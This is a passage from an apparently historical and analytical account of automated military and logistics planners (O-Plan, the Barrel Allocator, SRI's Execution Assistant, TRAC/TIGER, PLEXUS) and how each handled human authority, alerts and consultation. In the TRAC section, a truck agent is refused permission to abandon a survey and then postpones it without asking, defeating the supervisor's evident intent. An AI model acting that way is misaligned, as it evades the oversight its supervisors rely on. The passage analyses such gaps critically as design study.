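O-Plan's repair method was more complete than its scheme for authority. The O-Plan group first developed the method for Optimum-AIV, a planner that the European Space Agency commissioned for assembling and testing spacecraft. The group then rebuilt it for O-Plan and showed it in the project's third annual demonstration, in 1995. Drabble, Dalton and Tate (1997) explain the method in *Repairing Plans On-the-fly*.

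The planner relied on two tables. One listed the effects each step should have. The other, O-Plan's dependency structure, recorded the conditions each step needed and which earlier steps could supply them. A repair could start either when a step finished without one of its expected effects or when an unplanned event occurred.

When a step failed, O-Plan proceeded as follows:

1. The execution agent reported the step and the effects that had not occurred. The planner marked the step as executed and deleted the missing effects from the first table.
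2. It looked in the second table for conditions that depended on those effects. If there were none, it ignored the failure.
3. If there were some, it checked whether another step could still supply each condition. Where one could, it crossed out the failed supplier and left the plan as it was.
4. For the conditions that now had no supplier, it found what the group called the neck of the plan, the point after every step already executed and before every step still waiting. If several threads were running in parallel, it added an empty step there to join them.
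5. It put a "fix" issue on its agenda for each broken condition. The routine for this issue could use a suitable step already in the plan or add new actions after the neck.
6. Finally it posted an issue to continue execution. Steps that had been ready to start might now have to wait for the new actions.

The planner received each world event, such as a landslide blocking a road, as a time, a name and a list of effects. It added the event to the plan as a step that had already happened, much as SIPE had attributed surprises to "Mother Nature". It then removed any supplier whose contribution the event had undone and fixed the broken conditions in the same way. It recorded the event even if no conditions were broken, because the effects might matter to a later repair.

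As in CPEF, a failed action in O-Plan did not always lead to a repair. But O-Plan checked only whether a later step needed the missing effect. It did not count failures, so if the plan needed only one of eight missions to succeed, it would not have detected that six had failed. It also had no step for removing actions that had become pointless, whereas SIPE could remove a whole wedge.

O-Plan timed its repairs more simply than Cypress, which kept executing the unaffected threads while the planner worked. O-Plan's last step suggests that it sent out no new actions until it had finished the repair. Drabble and colleagues assumed that events would move slowly enough to keep the planner's picture of the world from becoming badly out of date during the repair.

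Glen Reece, a doctoral student in the group, built a more capable execution agent that also monitored a condition between the step that established it and the step that needed it. In a 1994 paper reprinted in the final report, he and Tate gave an example with the two steps seven days apart. Reece and Tate generated monitors from the dependency structure to cover the whole interval, which CPEF's generated monitors did not.

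### The evacuation of Pacifica

The 1995 demonstration used a small version of the Pacifica evacuation. Trucks or helicopters had to bring foreign nationals from outlying cities to Delta, where the island's airport was. The library held 12 operators, and the plans averaged 20 actions and took 40 to 60 seconds to generate. The group kept the problem small on purpose so that an audience could follow it. A simulator played the part of the island and reported the failures, for which the group had prepared four repairs:

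| Failure | Repair | What happens to the evacuees |
|---|---|---|
| Flat tyre | The driver changes it at the roadside | They arrive late, by a fixed amount of time |
| Broken engine, with time to spare | A crew comes from Delta and tows the truck there | They stay with the truck |
| Broken engine, with little time | A helicopter collects them, and the truck is abandoned | They fly to Delta |
| Broken engine, with little time | Another truck collects them | They continue by road |

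Suppose a truck's engine breaks down on the road. The planner deletes "engine working" from the effects the plan relied on. The rest of the journey needs that effect and no other step in the plan can supply it, so the planner places the neck after everything that has happened so far and adds one of the repairs after the neck. If towing would take too long, only the helicopter and the second truck remain. Drabble and colleagues do not explain how O-Plan chose between these two, and they give no times for the repairs.

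The demonstration also included changes to the task, such as collecting an extra group of evacuees. The person at the task assignment agent decided on these changes, and the planner fitted them into the running plan. When a truck broke down, though, the planner both chose how to repair the plan and made the repair.

Once a person had authorised execution, O-Plan could repair the plan by adding actions and carry on without requesting permission again, though this automatic repair ran only against a simulator. The group's earlier system, Optimum-AIV, went into regular use. It helped the user to repair a plan but did not make the repair itself. When a test failed, it could offer prepared recovery plans, point out which constraints the user might relax, and recall the alternatives to earlier decisions. By Drabble and colleagues' account, the Ariane 4 project used it to plan the production of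 the rocket's equipment bays, and chose it partly because managers could compare several scenarios on screen.

### Permission given in advance

Setting permissions by phase and level is useful before an operation starts. A commander who has issued only a warning order can be sure that the software will not move any forces or fill in details that might leak or that he might reject. Under an alert order, the planner might respond to a delay in mobilisation by also rewriting the deployment plan, but nobody could act on the new version until the commander issued the execute order, so he would have a chance to look at it.

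The limits have much less effect once the operation is under way, which is when most repairs happen. In Tate's table, the planner must have permission to plan at all six levels before any phase can run, so the limit on detail can no longer stop a repair during execution. After the execute order, there is no limit on phases either.

In the Pacifica scenario, the repairs of changing a tyre and sending a helicopter both fall within the phase in which the force evacuates people, so a commander who had authorised that phase would have authorised both. But if he had approved an evacuation by road because he had heard of anti-aircraft missiles near the city of Abyss, and nobody had entered that report, O-Plan could send the helicopter there without exceeding its authority. CPEF's preset responses had a similar weakness.

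The commander could change the planner's authority at any time, but he would first have to know that his reasons for granting it no longer held, and the planner might well receive that news before he did. Each O-Plan option carried its own assumptions about the world, so a rule could have suspended permission to execute an option when a reported event contradicted one of them, just as planning stopped at the authorised level. If a commander had released the clear-weather plan and a storm arrived, O-Plan would then have asked him before adapting it. Neither of Tate's papers on authority contains such a rule. It would not have helped with the missiles near Abyss, because nobody had recorded the commander's reason as an assumption.

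Reece and Tate described a more promising kind of limit, but for the execution agent. That agent could recover from a failure by itself as long as it still achieved the outcomes that later steps needed, within the time and resources allowed. Otherwise it had to report to the planner. Under the same rule, the planner could have planned a tyre change without asking the task assigner when the schedule had room for the delay, but it would have had to ask for a helicopter that was not in the original allocation. Someone would still have had to set the allowances well, because if they were too tight, the planner would have had to ask the task assigner about even minor repairs.

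Tate's scheme also assumed that one person, at the task assignment agent, gave the permission. O-Plan could have recorded that a phase was authorised, but it had no way to determine whose authorisation counted, the question Waller and Glosson had argued about during the Gulf War.

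## Choosing among airlift schedule repairs with the Barrel Allocator

CPEF asked its user how to make a repair, while O-Plan chose repairs itself. The Barrel Allocator, a scheduling program from Carnegie Mellon University, could find several ways to fit a mission into a full schedule and compare them for the person deciding. Stephen Smith, Marcel Becker and Laurence Kramer developed it for the U.S. Air Force's Air Mobility Command (AMC), which flies transport and tanker aircraft. The program assigned aircraft to missions that other people had already requested, and did not plan attacks.

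In the 1980s, Smith's earlier OPIS system revised factory schedules after surprises such as machine breakdowns. A grounded aircraft causes much the same problem, since too little capacity is left to do all the promised work.

### The barrel masters' problem

AMC's schedulers, called barrel masters, work in the Tanker Airlift Control Center (TACC). Once other staff have planned a mission, the barrel master finds an aircraft and a crew for it. *The Airlift Domain*, a description of the command's planning software, says the name "barrel master" is historical and credits the Allocator jointly to Carnegie Mellon and the contractor BBN. In Second Line of Defense's *The Adjudication Piece* (2011), an interview at the TACC, Major Corinne Bonner said that demand for tankers far exceeded supply, partly because of which organisation owned which aircraft.

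The centre's parent organisation had about 1,300 transport and tanker aircraft and 15 wings (large Air Force units, each with its own base), according to Second Line of Defense's *TACC Special Report* (2011). *The AMC Scheduling Problem* (Kramer and Smith, 2005) puts the workload at hundreds of missions a week.

*Task Swapping for Schedule Improvement* (Kramer and Smith, 2004) defined a simplified version of the problem. Each mission has a pickup point, a delivery point, an earliest pickup time, a latest delivery time and a priority. Each wing has a home base and a fixed number of aircraft available for this work, and only some wings can fly a given mission. A mission occupies one aircraft from the time the aircraft leaves home until it returns, so the empty flights at either end also use capacity. A schedule is feasible if every mission in it meets its times and no wing uses more aircraft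 than it has available.

There are usually too many missions to schedule them all. The Allocator built a first schedule quickly by placing missions in order of priority, and labelled those that did not fit "unassignable". Kramer and Smith did not look for the best possible schedule because the problem was too large and new requests would soon have made such a schedule obsolete.

Barrel masters also have to act on requests as they arrive, without knowing what later ones will be. Smith, Becker and Kramer (2004) pointed out in *Continuous Management of Airlift and Tanker Resources* that after barrel masters have told a wing what to fly, any improvement to the schedule has to be worth the trouble of changing it. When an urgent request came in, the Allocator therefore reworked selected assignments and tried to leave most of the others alone. It could also merge missions when one aircraft was due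 to deliver cargo where another was due to pick some up. A single aircraft could then fly both missions, avoiding an empty flight home and an empty flight out.

### Making room for one more mission

Kramer and Smith published a method for this kind of rearrangement, which they called task swapping. In an invented example, a wing has two aircraft and three missions, each already using its earliest pickup time. Times are in hours from the start of the schedule.

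| Mission | Leaves home | Picks up | Delivers | Back home | Delivery deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8 | 14 | 17 | 14 |
| B | 8 | 11 | 19 | 22 | 34 |
| C | 19 | 22 | 31 | 34 | 31 |

A new mission cannot pick up before hour 10 and must deliver by hour 30. Its aircraft needs 3 hours to reach the pickup point, 8 to make the delivery and 3 to get home, a total of 14. The aircraft could leave no earlier than hour 7 and would be back by hour 33. Within that span, the longest stretch with an aircraft free is 11 hours, from hour 22 to hour 33, so the mission does not fit.

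1. The program lists the periods when both aircraft are away. A and B overlap from hour 8 to 17, and B and C from hour 19 to 22.
2. It removes enough missions to clear those periods, preferring the ones that should be easiest to place again. One of Kramer and Smith's rules divides the aircraft time a mission needs by the length of its permitted window, and a low result means a flexible mission. A scores 12/6, or 2.0. B scores 14/23, or 0.61, and C scores 15/9, or 1.67. The program removes B, which clears both periods.
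3. It puts the new mission in the earliest available slot. The aircraft leaves at hour 7, delivers at hour 18 and is home at hour 21.
4. It looks for a new place for B. An aircraft is free from hour 21, so B can deliver at hour 32, two hours before its deadline.
5. If B had not fitted, the program would have tried to make room for it by removing another mission, and so on down a chain. It never removes a mission it has just placed. If the chain fails, it restores the original schedule and leaves the new mission out.

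During the search, a mission can displace one of higher priority. The program keeps the result only if it has found a feasible place for every mission it removed, so no scheduled mission is dropped. That makes automatic swapping much easier to accept than CPEF's automatic repairs, which could change the plan's goals.

B's crew now leaves 13 hours later, which carries no penalty in the model because B still arrives on time. The delay may matter to the crew, though, particularly if they have already begun their rest period. The flexibility rule also averages over all the wings that could fly a mission, so if the distances are the same, a mission that ten wings could fly scores no better than one that only one wing could fly.

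### When a limit has to give way

Suppose instead that B's deadline is hour 28. The same swap would deliver B four hours late, and A and C cannot move without missing their deadlines, so no rearrangement satisfies every limit.

Becker and Smith (2000) wrote in *Mixed-Initiative Resource Management* that in such situations the Allocator could generate and compare different ways of relaxing the constraints. The project's web page, Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *AMC Barrelmaster Scheduling*, calls this the semi-automated mode, in which the program prepares options for a planner. The planner could view the schedule by mission, by resource or on a map.

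Kramer and Smith's definition of the problem has three kinds of limit that someone could loosen: the delivery deadlines, the number of aircraft a wing provides, and the list of wings suitable for a mission. In the invented case, assume that the new mission has a higher priority than B, and that the only other wing with an aircraft to spare flies a smaller type. A planner would then have these options:

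| Limit that gives way | Change to the schedule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The new mission's deadline | It waits until B is home at hour 22 | It arrives 3 hours late, and no other mission moves |
| B's deadline | B leaves at hour 21 | The new mission is on time, and B is 4 hours late |
| The wing's number of aircraft | The wing provides a third aircraft | Every mission is on time, but the wing is one aircraft over its limit for 11 hours |
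| The list of suitable wings | The other wing flies the new mission | It is on time, but a fifth of the cargo stays behind |

Any of several facts missing from these figures could reverse the choice. The third aircraft, which looks best on paper, may be disassembled in a hangar. If the destination airfield closes at hour 31, a three-hour delay means the cargo arrives the next morning. The requesting unit may have padded B's deadline by half a day. A barrel master can check these facts with a call or two.

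With the Barrel Allocator, the airlift planner chooses among finished repairs, whereas CPEF's user had to respond to the failed breach before seeing how any response would change the plan. The airlift planner can also see that one option leaves every other mission unchanged, which matters if the crews have already received their orders.

Kramer and Smith (2002), in *Optimizing for Change*, argued that even an optimal schedule is of little use if its users cannot understand it. They thought this applied even where the eventual aim was full automation, because users still have to accept the system and someone has to validate it. Smith, Hildum and Crimm (2003), in *Interactive Resource Management in the Comirem Planner*, drew similar lessons for a related program. They wanted people to be able to delegate more or less of a decision depending on the circumstances and to see its effects graphically,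 and they wanted changes kept local where possible. These designers' principles are plausible, but Kramer and Smith's experiments on task swapping did not test them.

### Tests on 100 scheduling problems

For those experiments, Kramer and Smith made 100 problems from a set of AMC data by randomly cutting the number of aircraft in each wing. In the mildest 20 problems, a wing lost up to 10% of its aircraft, and in the harshest 20 it lost up to 50%. The initial schedules, built in order of priority, left out an average of 21.83 missions per problem. The program, running on an ordinary PC of the time, then tried to fit them in.

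| Search method | Missions left out, on average | Seconds, on average |
|---|---|---|
| First schedule, no swapping | 21.83 | not given |
| Remove the most flexible missions | 14.81 | 529 |
| The same, with no unnecessary removals | 14.42 | 78 |
| The same, with chains of at most 8 levels | 14.58 | 37 |
| Remove the missions with least competition for their time slots, and clear only as much time as needed | 13.71 | 79 |
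| Up to ten further passes, with some randomness in the choice of mission to remove | 12.10 | 770 |

The third row is relevant to SRI's argument for conservative repair, which SRI had made without measurements. In the original version, the program might remove one mission for every fully booked period, even when removing a single mission had already cleared two. In these problems, avoiding the extra removals made the search more than six times faster and fitted in slightly more missions. Kramer and Smith had suspected that it might hurt the schedule, because displaced missions would have less room to go back into.

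In hundreds of runs, searches that followed a chain of displaced missions much beyond 8 to 10 levels almost always failed, although a rare one succeeded at around 20. Cutting the search off at 8 levels halved the time and left out an average of only 0.16 more missions per problem. Kramer and Smith introduced the limit for speed, but it would also make the repairs easier to explain, because a barrel master would have trouble following a chain of twenty displacements.

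The ranking of the rules was less stable. In *Maximizing Flexibility*, Kramer and Smith (2003) had presented the flexibility rule as better than the others, and it had placed 42% of the missions left out of the first schedule. On the new and comparable problems it placed about a third, and the rule based on competition for time slots produced better schedules. They conceded that flexibility was not as clearly the best rule as they had thought, though it still needed the least computation.

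These are good measurements of a search method, but they do not show how well the Allocator handled a day's changes. Each problem began with a fresh schedule, and the authors counted only the missions left out and the time taken, not how many missions moved or how far. They thought the method would also suit a sudden loss of aircraft, but did not test this. In a follow-up, *Maximizing Availability*, Kramer and Smith (2005) proposed placing a new mission where they expected the most spare capacity, and reported that this kept schedules more stable than their earlier policy.

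No human planner took part in the 100 problems either, so the results don't show how well people choose among the options. The project's web page reports that a different kind of trial, using historical AMC data, indicated that the Allocator could substantially reduce non-productive flying, but it gives no figure. Comparisons with past schedules also tend to make software look better than it is, because an assignment that looks wasteful in the records may have had an unrecorded reason.

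### Whether the command used it

By the project's account, AMC staff reviewed the Allocator favourably. The team installed a trial version at the control centre, and the Allocator was due to enter operational use in August 1999 as part of AMC's new Consolidated Air Mobility Planning System (CAMPS). Becker and Smith's paper instead gave the date as early 2000. Smith and his co-authors later wrote that an airlift version had joined CAMPS as an "experimental module" in September 2000, with a tanker module to follow in May 2003.

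After that, the published descriptions don't show the tool moving further into use. In 2003 Kramer and Smith called the airlift application "fielded", but two years later they wrote that the tool was "transitioning into daily operations". In *Airlift Mission Monitoring and Dynamic Rescheduling*, Wilkins, Smith and colleagues (2008) used almost the same words for the scheduler underlying their new program for managing flights in progress. The accounts may refer to different modules, with the airlift part in use while the tanker part was still being introduced. Schedulers may also have had the tool on their machines and used it when it suited them.

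All of these accounts come from the people who built the software. They show that it reached the control centre, which is further than CPEF got. AMC also funded some of the research through a subcontract with Northrop Grumman, and it would probably have stopped if it had found the tool useless. The accounts do not show how many barrel masters relied on the tool or how often they rejected all its options.

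Evidence from outside the team is indirect. An undated document from USTRANSCOM, the command that runs American military transport, describes plans for another system that would offer options to planners at the same control centre when a runway closed, a diplomatic clearance expired or a crew or aircraft had a problem. This sounds very much like the Allocator's purpose. Either the Allocator had not become established, or the command wanted a system that covered more of the work.

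The same gap was visible in August 2024, when Breaking Defense reported that U.S. Air Force airlift planners were trying out newer AI software that made recommendations aircraft by aircraft but could not yet export them to the air operations centre's tasking tools. The airlift control centre had meanwhile begun replacing phone calls between its staff with chat messages, which it could automate. Even when a scheduler's recommendations are good, having to retype them puts it at a disadvantage against a phone call.

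### How much of this suits an air campaign

An air campaign has a scheduling problem much like AMC's because strikes share tankers. After the commander picks a new target, a program like the Allocator could show which missions would lose a tanker, which could fly two hours later, and which would have to be canceled. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want software that does roughly this. CPEF had too little information about resources to do it.

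Airlift repairs are easier to compare than choices of target. They differ in hours, aircraft and tonnes, most of which the planner can know before deciding, and the destination airfield is fixed. Suppose CPEF had offered its user two finished repairs for the failed breach at Sentani, a second attack there with 10 sorties or a wider breach through Rockatoon with 16. Software could count the sorties and list the missions that would lose aircraft, but whether either attack would silence the launchers would depend on defences that the staff could not see and on how the enemy reacted.

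It would be safer to calculate only the effects on the staff's own forces and leave the estimate of the enemy to the people responsible for it, even though this makes the options harder to compare. A column for the chance of success would look as reliable as the column for sorties, and an officer short of time might choose an option based on it.

Barrel masters also find out quickly whether they chose well, because they can see whether the cargo arrives. Over some months they can learn which of the program's options to distrust. A commander who widens a breach may not know for days whether it was necessary, and never finds out what the other option would have done.

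The Allocator could also take priorities as given, since each mission came with one. Someone with authority must set those priorities before a program can protect high-priority missions, but in the Gulf War, priorities shifted within days and the generals disputed who could change a target.

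## Later rules for when to alert or consult a person

CPEF responded to an event in the same way whether the user was idle or busy with other problems. SRI gave more consideration to the user's time in its later work, including the monitoring software it based on CPEF modules for the Small Unit Operations programme, which dealt with Army units of up to a few hundred soldiers.

In 2003 David Wilkins, the creator of SIPE, and his SRI colleagues Thomas Lee and Pauline Berry described the Army software, which they called the Execution Assistant, in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*. It ran on PRS, as CPEF's Plan Manager had, and could still derive monitors from a plan's preconditions. For Army plans, though, it watched places the planners had marked, such as decision points, where enemy activity requires the commander to make a choice. The planners therefore chose much of what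 the software watched, whereas CPEF had derived this from its planning operators.

The Execution Assistant alerted the commander, who chose the response; it did not repair plans itself. Wilkins, Lee and Berry explained that soldiers were unwilling to hand decisions to a machine and that mistakes could be fatal, so the software would have to be proven first. They hoped that useful alerts would lead soldiers to trust the software enough to accept more automation later.

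### More reports than anyone can read

In SRI's design, every soldier and vehicle carried equipment that reported its position, and a network relayed these reports along with sensor sightings of the enemy. The assistant had to handle a dozen or more reports a second. Each commander, from platoon level (about 30 soldiers) to battalion level (400 to 600), had a separate copy of the assistant that held the plan for that unit.

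The simplest rule, sending an alert whenever a report contradicts the plan, would produce too many alerts. If a squad of ten were 20 minutes late in reaching a hill, and each soldier's equipment reported every ten seconds, the commander would receive 1,200 alerts about the same delay and would switch the assistant off. Wilkins, Lee and Berry cite a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86% of the alarms were false. They thought that a similar rate would make a monitor useless in a fast-moving operation.

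Someone also has to define "late" and "at the hill". The average of ten positions may be a spot where nobody is standing, such as when the squad is strung out along a curving road. One soldier on the hill may be enough to observe a valley, but an attack may need all ten. SRI therefore wrote separate checks for different types of mission. It listed 62 types, based on Army field manuals, and implemented 37. The checks covered only time and location, so they would not have triggered an alert if a platoon reached its objective on schedule after losing half its soldiers.

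### What an interruption is worth

To decide which departures from the plan to report, Wilkins, Lee and Berry separated the value of information from the value of an alert. The value of information is how much a fact matters to the decisions its receiver has to make. The value of an alert is how much it matters to draw the receiver's attention to that fact now. It depends on the value of the information and on the benefits and drawbacks of interrupting.

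Important information can have a low alert value. A commander directing a rescue under fire may be better off not hearing, for ten minutes, that tomorrow's supply convoy has lost its escort. Old information can have a high alert value. Suppose the commander learned an hour ago that a bridge was down and is now about to send vehicles across it. The information itself has no value to a commander who remembers it, but a reminder could save the vehicles.

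In principle, one could calculate the value of information by taking the expected result of the best choice made with it and subtracting the expected result of the best choice made without it. This requires a list of every choice and a number for every outcome. Wilkins, Lee and Berry thought this impossible for small unit operations, where a commander might be worried about something as hard to model as foreign news coverage of the fighting. They also pointed out that the theory assumes a decision maker with unlimited capacity to absorb and analyse information. For such a person, the value of information would equal the value of being alerted to it, because the interruption would do no harm.

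SRI worked with military experts to write rules that either rejected a possible alert or gave it one of four priority levels already in military use. The highest level, "flash", was generally for threats to life, such as a first contact with the enemy or a risk that friendly units would fire on each other. The next was "immediate". Each level looked different on the commander's screen. Wilkins, Lee and Berry preferred these broad categories to a numerical score because precise results from an inaccurate model can create false confidence.

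Ideally, the rules would also have used what the commander already knew and how busy he was. The assistant could not observe either. Apart from general features of the situation, such as the pace of the operation, it had only a record of past events and of the alerts it had already sent. It used this record to limit repetition, with these default settings:

- For 90 seconds after an alert about the enemy, or 120 seconds after one about friendly forces, it did not send another of the same type about the same unit or threat.
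- After that, it could repeat an alert if the problem had become significantly worse, generally at a lower priority.
- After 12 minutes, it stopped counting the earlier alert, because the commander might have forgotten it.
- If several parts of a unit had the same problem, it could combine the alerts into one about the whole unit.

Users could change these settings, and a plan could change others for a particular mission. For example, the assistant normally ignored delays of less than 30 seconds, but a closely timed attack might need a limit of 10 seconds.

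### One decision about an alert

In an invented example, four enemy vehicles approach a reconnaissance platoon. The commander has defined "significantly closer" as at least a quarter closer than at the last alert. The other settings are SRI's defaults.

| Time | Distance to the vehicles | What the assistant checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00:00 | 1,200 m | First contact, no earlier alert | Flash alert |
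| 08:01:00 | 800 m | One minute since the last alert, less than the 90-second limit | No alert |
| 08:01:40 | 750 m | Limit has passed; more than a third closer than at the last alert | Alert at a lower priority |
| 08:06:00 | 700 m | Only 7% closer than at the last alert | No alert |
| 08:14:00 | 700 m | Last alert is over 12 minutes old and no longer counts | Alert |

Over 14 minutes, the assistant sends three alerts, where the simplest rule would have sent one for every sensor report. The result at 08:01:00 is questionable because the vehicles have covered 400 metres in a minute, and the commander hears nothing for another 40 seconds. The delay is reasonable if he saw the first alert and is already moving the platoon. If he was on the radio and missed it, he urgently needed a second one. The assistant records what it sent but not whether he took it in, so it cannot distinguish the two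 cases. Requiring him to acknowledge flash alerts would help, but would give him another task at the worst moment.

Alerts about enemy threats and friendly fire needed further rules. Many enemy sightings might be close to a unit at once, so the assistant grouped them into a single threat and reported only significant changes in its strength or distance. Because friendly units are often within weapons range of one another, the assistant warned of the risk of friendly fire only when one unit was both within range of another and inside that other unit's assigned area. Special rules covered cases such as two units that had both strayed.

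The assistant intervened earlier when someone requested artillery or other fire. If friendly forces were too close to the target, it warned the person making the request and required a confirmation. If that person confirmed, it immediately alerted the forces near the target. The person could therefore cancel the request before anyone fired, whereas CPEF's user had no chance to refuse a repaired plan before the system installed it.

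### Tests with a simulated battle and with robots

Wilkins, Lee and Berry tested the assistant on two scenarios in a detailed military simulator. In the main test, 90 minutes of fast-moving combat produced over 45,000 events, and the assistant's first filter passed 13,000 on for comparison with the plan. The final column below is calculated from their counts.

| Commander | Missions in the plan | Alerts | Flash alerts | Average time between alerts in the battle |
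|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion | 41 | 78, all but 5 during the battle | 26 | 74 seconds |
| Company | 11 | 36 | 14 | 2.5 minutes |
| Platoon | 6 | 7 | 2 | 13 minutes |

SRI and its military experts judged that the assistant had reported every important situation. They considered fewer than 10% of the alerts, and none of the flash alerts, too unimportant to send. The assistant issued alerts within two seconds of receiving a report, faster than the five seconds users had asked for. To reach this speed, SRI had to change PRS because it could not handle more than about 12 new facts a second without long delays.

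Different commanders' copies of the software could issue different alerts. Around 08:05 in the scenario, a platoon from A Company strayed towards one from B Company, and both the battalion's copy and A Company's issued a flash alert. Enemy vehicles also appeared at a decision point, meeting the battalion plan's condition for an attack. Only the battalion commander was alerted to this, because A Company's plan did not include the attack.

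The figure of under 10% is weaker evidence than it looks, because SRI had developed its rules with the help of military experts, so the judges were not independent of the software, and no commander fought the battle using it. It is also not comparable with the 86% from the intensive care unit, which measured false alarms, while SRI's judges assessed whether alerts were worth sending. Even if every alert was worth sending, a battalion commander who received one every 74 seconds would have had little time to think about anything else, although his staff could have handled some of them. Wilkins, Lee and Berry thought the rate acceptable and said they had preferred sending too many alerts to missing one, but they acknowledged that they had no firm data on how many unwanted alerts would harm a user's performance.

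The second test used a small team of ground robots that searched for and chased other robots. SRI adapted the Army software to them in about one person-week. Each robot ran its own copy, which sent alerts to both the robot's control program and the human operator. If a robot lost sight of its target, an immediate alert had high value for the control program, which had to adjust the search. It had low value for the operator because the robot might find the target again in a few seconds, so the software waited for a set interval before alerting the operator.

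The developers also had to allow for harmless behaviour that looked like failure. A turning robot might not be getting any closer to its destination, and a stopped one might be waiting for a satellite signal. After trials in simulation, SRI ran two real robots against two others that tried to evade them. The software detected the listed events within a second. SRI found the alert for a robot that had sent no report for five seconds especially useful, since this usually meant a fault in the robot or the network. Wilkins, Lee and Berry again judged that the software had caught every important situation, but they gave no count of unwanted alerts for the robots.

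### Permission and consultation

The Execution Assistant had rules for when to inform a person. Karen Myers, who had led CPEF, and David Morley later worked out rules for when software has to involve a person in its decisions. *Directing Agent Communities* (Myers and Morley, 2001) described TRAC, a framework in which a human supervisor directs a group of software agents. Their prototype, TIGER, simulated the aftermath of a hurricane in Central America. Each agent controlled a truck or helicopter that surveyed roads, bridges and towns and could also respond to medical emergencies.

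In TRAC, an agent could by default carry out any plan in its library without asking. The supervisor added two kinds of restriction and could change them as the work went on. O-Plan had worked the other way round, with a commander releasing levels of detail and phases of a plan one at a time.

Under a permission requirement, an agent must get approval before taking certain actions. In one of Myers and Morley's examples, an agent must obtain permission before abandoning a survey task with a priority above 3. The agent first chooses an action, and the supervisor then accepts or refuses it.

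A consultation requirement names a decision that the agent must leave to the supervisor. Their example is the location of a staging base, from which vehicles set out. The supervisor chooses the location instead of reviewing one the agent has proposed. This takes more of the supervisor's time but avoids the risk of approving a mediocre suggestion because it is already on the screen.

Each permission requirement has two parts, a situation in which it applies and a type of action that it covers. The situation can include facts about the world, the agent's goal and what it is doing at the time. To describe types of action, Myers and Morley labelled the plans in each agent's library with features such as "abandon", "postpone" or "ignore". An agent then went through these steps when something happened:

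1. It listed the plans that applied to the event and ranked them.
2. It checked the top plan against the permission requirements.
3. If a requirement covered the plan, the agent asked the supervisor. Otherwise it went ahead.
4. If the supervisor refused, it repeated the check with the next plan, until it found one it could use or ran out of plans.

Suppose a truck is surveying bridges, a task with priority 5, when it receives news of a medical emergency. Its preferred plan is to abandon the survey and help. The requirement covers abandoning the survey, so the agent asks for permission, and the supervisor refuses because engineers are waiting for the survey. The agent's second plan is to postpone the survey and help. That plan is labeled "postpone" rather than "abandon", so the agent carries it out without asking, and the engineers still have to wait. A person would have understood the reason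 for the refusal, but the agent learned only that one plan was not allowed. To prevent this, the supervisor would have to add "postpone" to the requirement in advance.

Myers and Morley gave no general rule for what an agent should do if the supervisor doesn't reply. It could wait, treat silence as a refusal and try its next plan, or treat silence as permission. Waiting is dangerous if the situation is getting worse, and treating silence as permission lets the agent act without approval whenever the supervisor is too busy to answer. Treating silence as a refusal fits their procedure best, because the agent already has another plan to try, but that plan may be worse for everyone. One of their examples offers a partial solution. It requires consultation about staging bases only when the agent is in radio contact, so an agent that is out of contact chooses for itself. This doesn't help when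 the supervisor is connected but busy.

The 2001 prototype enforced permission requirements. Myers and Morley also described consultation requirements but did not list them among the prototype's working features. They left the design of the supervisor's screen outside the project, so their framework covered when to ask a person but not what the person would need to know to answer. They wrote that TIGER already demonstrated the value of directing agents in this way, but reported no trial with supervisors.

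### When instructions conflict

Supervisors could also tell agents how to do their work, for instance to survey the west coast by helicopter. Myers and Morley (2002) explained in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance* that these preferences could contradict one another, as when one favours a plan that another forbids. Rules about permission and consultation could not, because if two permission requirements cover the same action, the agent just needs approval for it.

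Myers and Morley described several types of conflict between preferences. In a direct conflict, two preferences recommend incompatible responses to the same event, which is easy to detect. In an indirect conflict, each recommendation is possible by itself, but the resulting plans later interfere, perhaps because both need the same helicopter. They set indirect conflicts aside because predicting them was still an unsolved problem.

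A preference can also conflict with the situation. Suppose the supervisor has told agents to take on any medical emergency that involves more than five people, and one arises while every vehicle is busy. The plans for taking it on need a free vehicle, so the only available response is to ignore the emergency, which the instruction rules out. A program that treated the instruction as a filter would have no response left, although the supervisor plainly wanted someone to go.

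In the 2001 version, the supervisor's preferences had an order of importance, and when two contradicted each other, the agent followed the more important one. The 2002 version could also change what agents were already doing, for example by interrupting a less important task to free a truck for the emergency. Both methods were automatic. Myers and Morley left out methods that involved the supervisor, though they agreed that a complete system would need them. Yet a conflict between a supervisor's own instructions is a good reason to consult him, since he is most likely to know which one he cares about. In 2001 Myers and Morley had suggested, as later work, that an agent might start a dialogue when following its instructions would interfere with its goals.

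The agent would still need a rule for when such a question justified an interruption. Permission and consultation requirements include no estimate of an alert's value, so they apply whenever their conditions hold, however many requests the supervisor has waiting. Wilkins, Lee and Berry regarded the TRAC framework as complementary to their own work, and the two would work well together. A permission requirement could identify the decisions that belong to the supervisor, and an estimate of an alert's value could determine which request he sees first.

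### PLEXUS and the return to air operations

DARPA returned to replanning air operations in its JAGUAR programme (Joint Air/Ground Operations Unified Adaptive Replanning). Lockheed Martin built the plan-monitoring part of the system, including PLEXUS, a program that kept the current plan up to date. McCormick, Belov and colleagues (2010), in *Plan Maintenance for Continuous Execution Management*, described CPEF as a valuable earlier effort but did not build on its software. They thought it unclear how CPEF inferred problems from observations and how it handled plans with alternative branches.

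The first criticism was fair, because in CPEF a person assessed the situation. JAGUAR's monitor assessed it automatically from reports that aircraft sent over data links. JAGUAR did not fully deal with the second problem. PLEXUS could represent plans with branches, but JAGUAR's plan generator could not produce them.

According to McCormick and colleagues, the Air Force already had good tools for writing the air tasking order but weaker ones for changing it during execution. JAGUAR was meant to help the staff manage more than 300 interdependent missions. When the monitor detected a possible risk to an objective, it sent the planner a message naming the missions and objectives affected. The planner produced a repair, and PLEXUS inserted it into the running plan and notified the monitoring programs only of the parts that had changed.

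PLEXUS could also modify a mission in progress. If fighters were circling in readiness and the planner gave them a target, PLEXUS marked the circling as interrupted and added the new actions after it. It therefore recorded exactly which action a crew was performing when the plan changed.

Each action in the plan had a state, such as planned, active, complete or failed, and PLEXUS used fixed rules to infer one state from another. Two of these rules affected what a person would find out.

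Under the first rule, an action failed if any of its parts failed, and a plan failed if any of its actions did. CPEF had avoided this by using thresholds. Even if each mission in a 450-mission plan had only a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, PLEXUS would mark the plan as failed on about 99% of days. Plan writers could limit the effect by structuring a plan differently, but they would have had to anticipate the problem.

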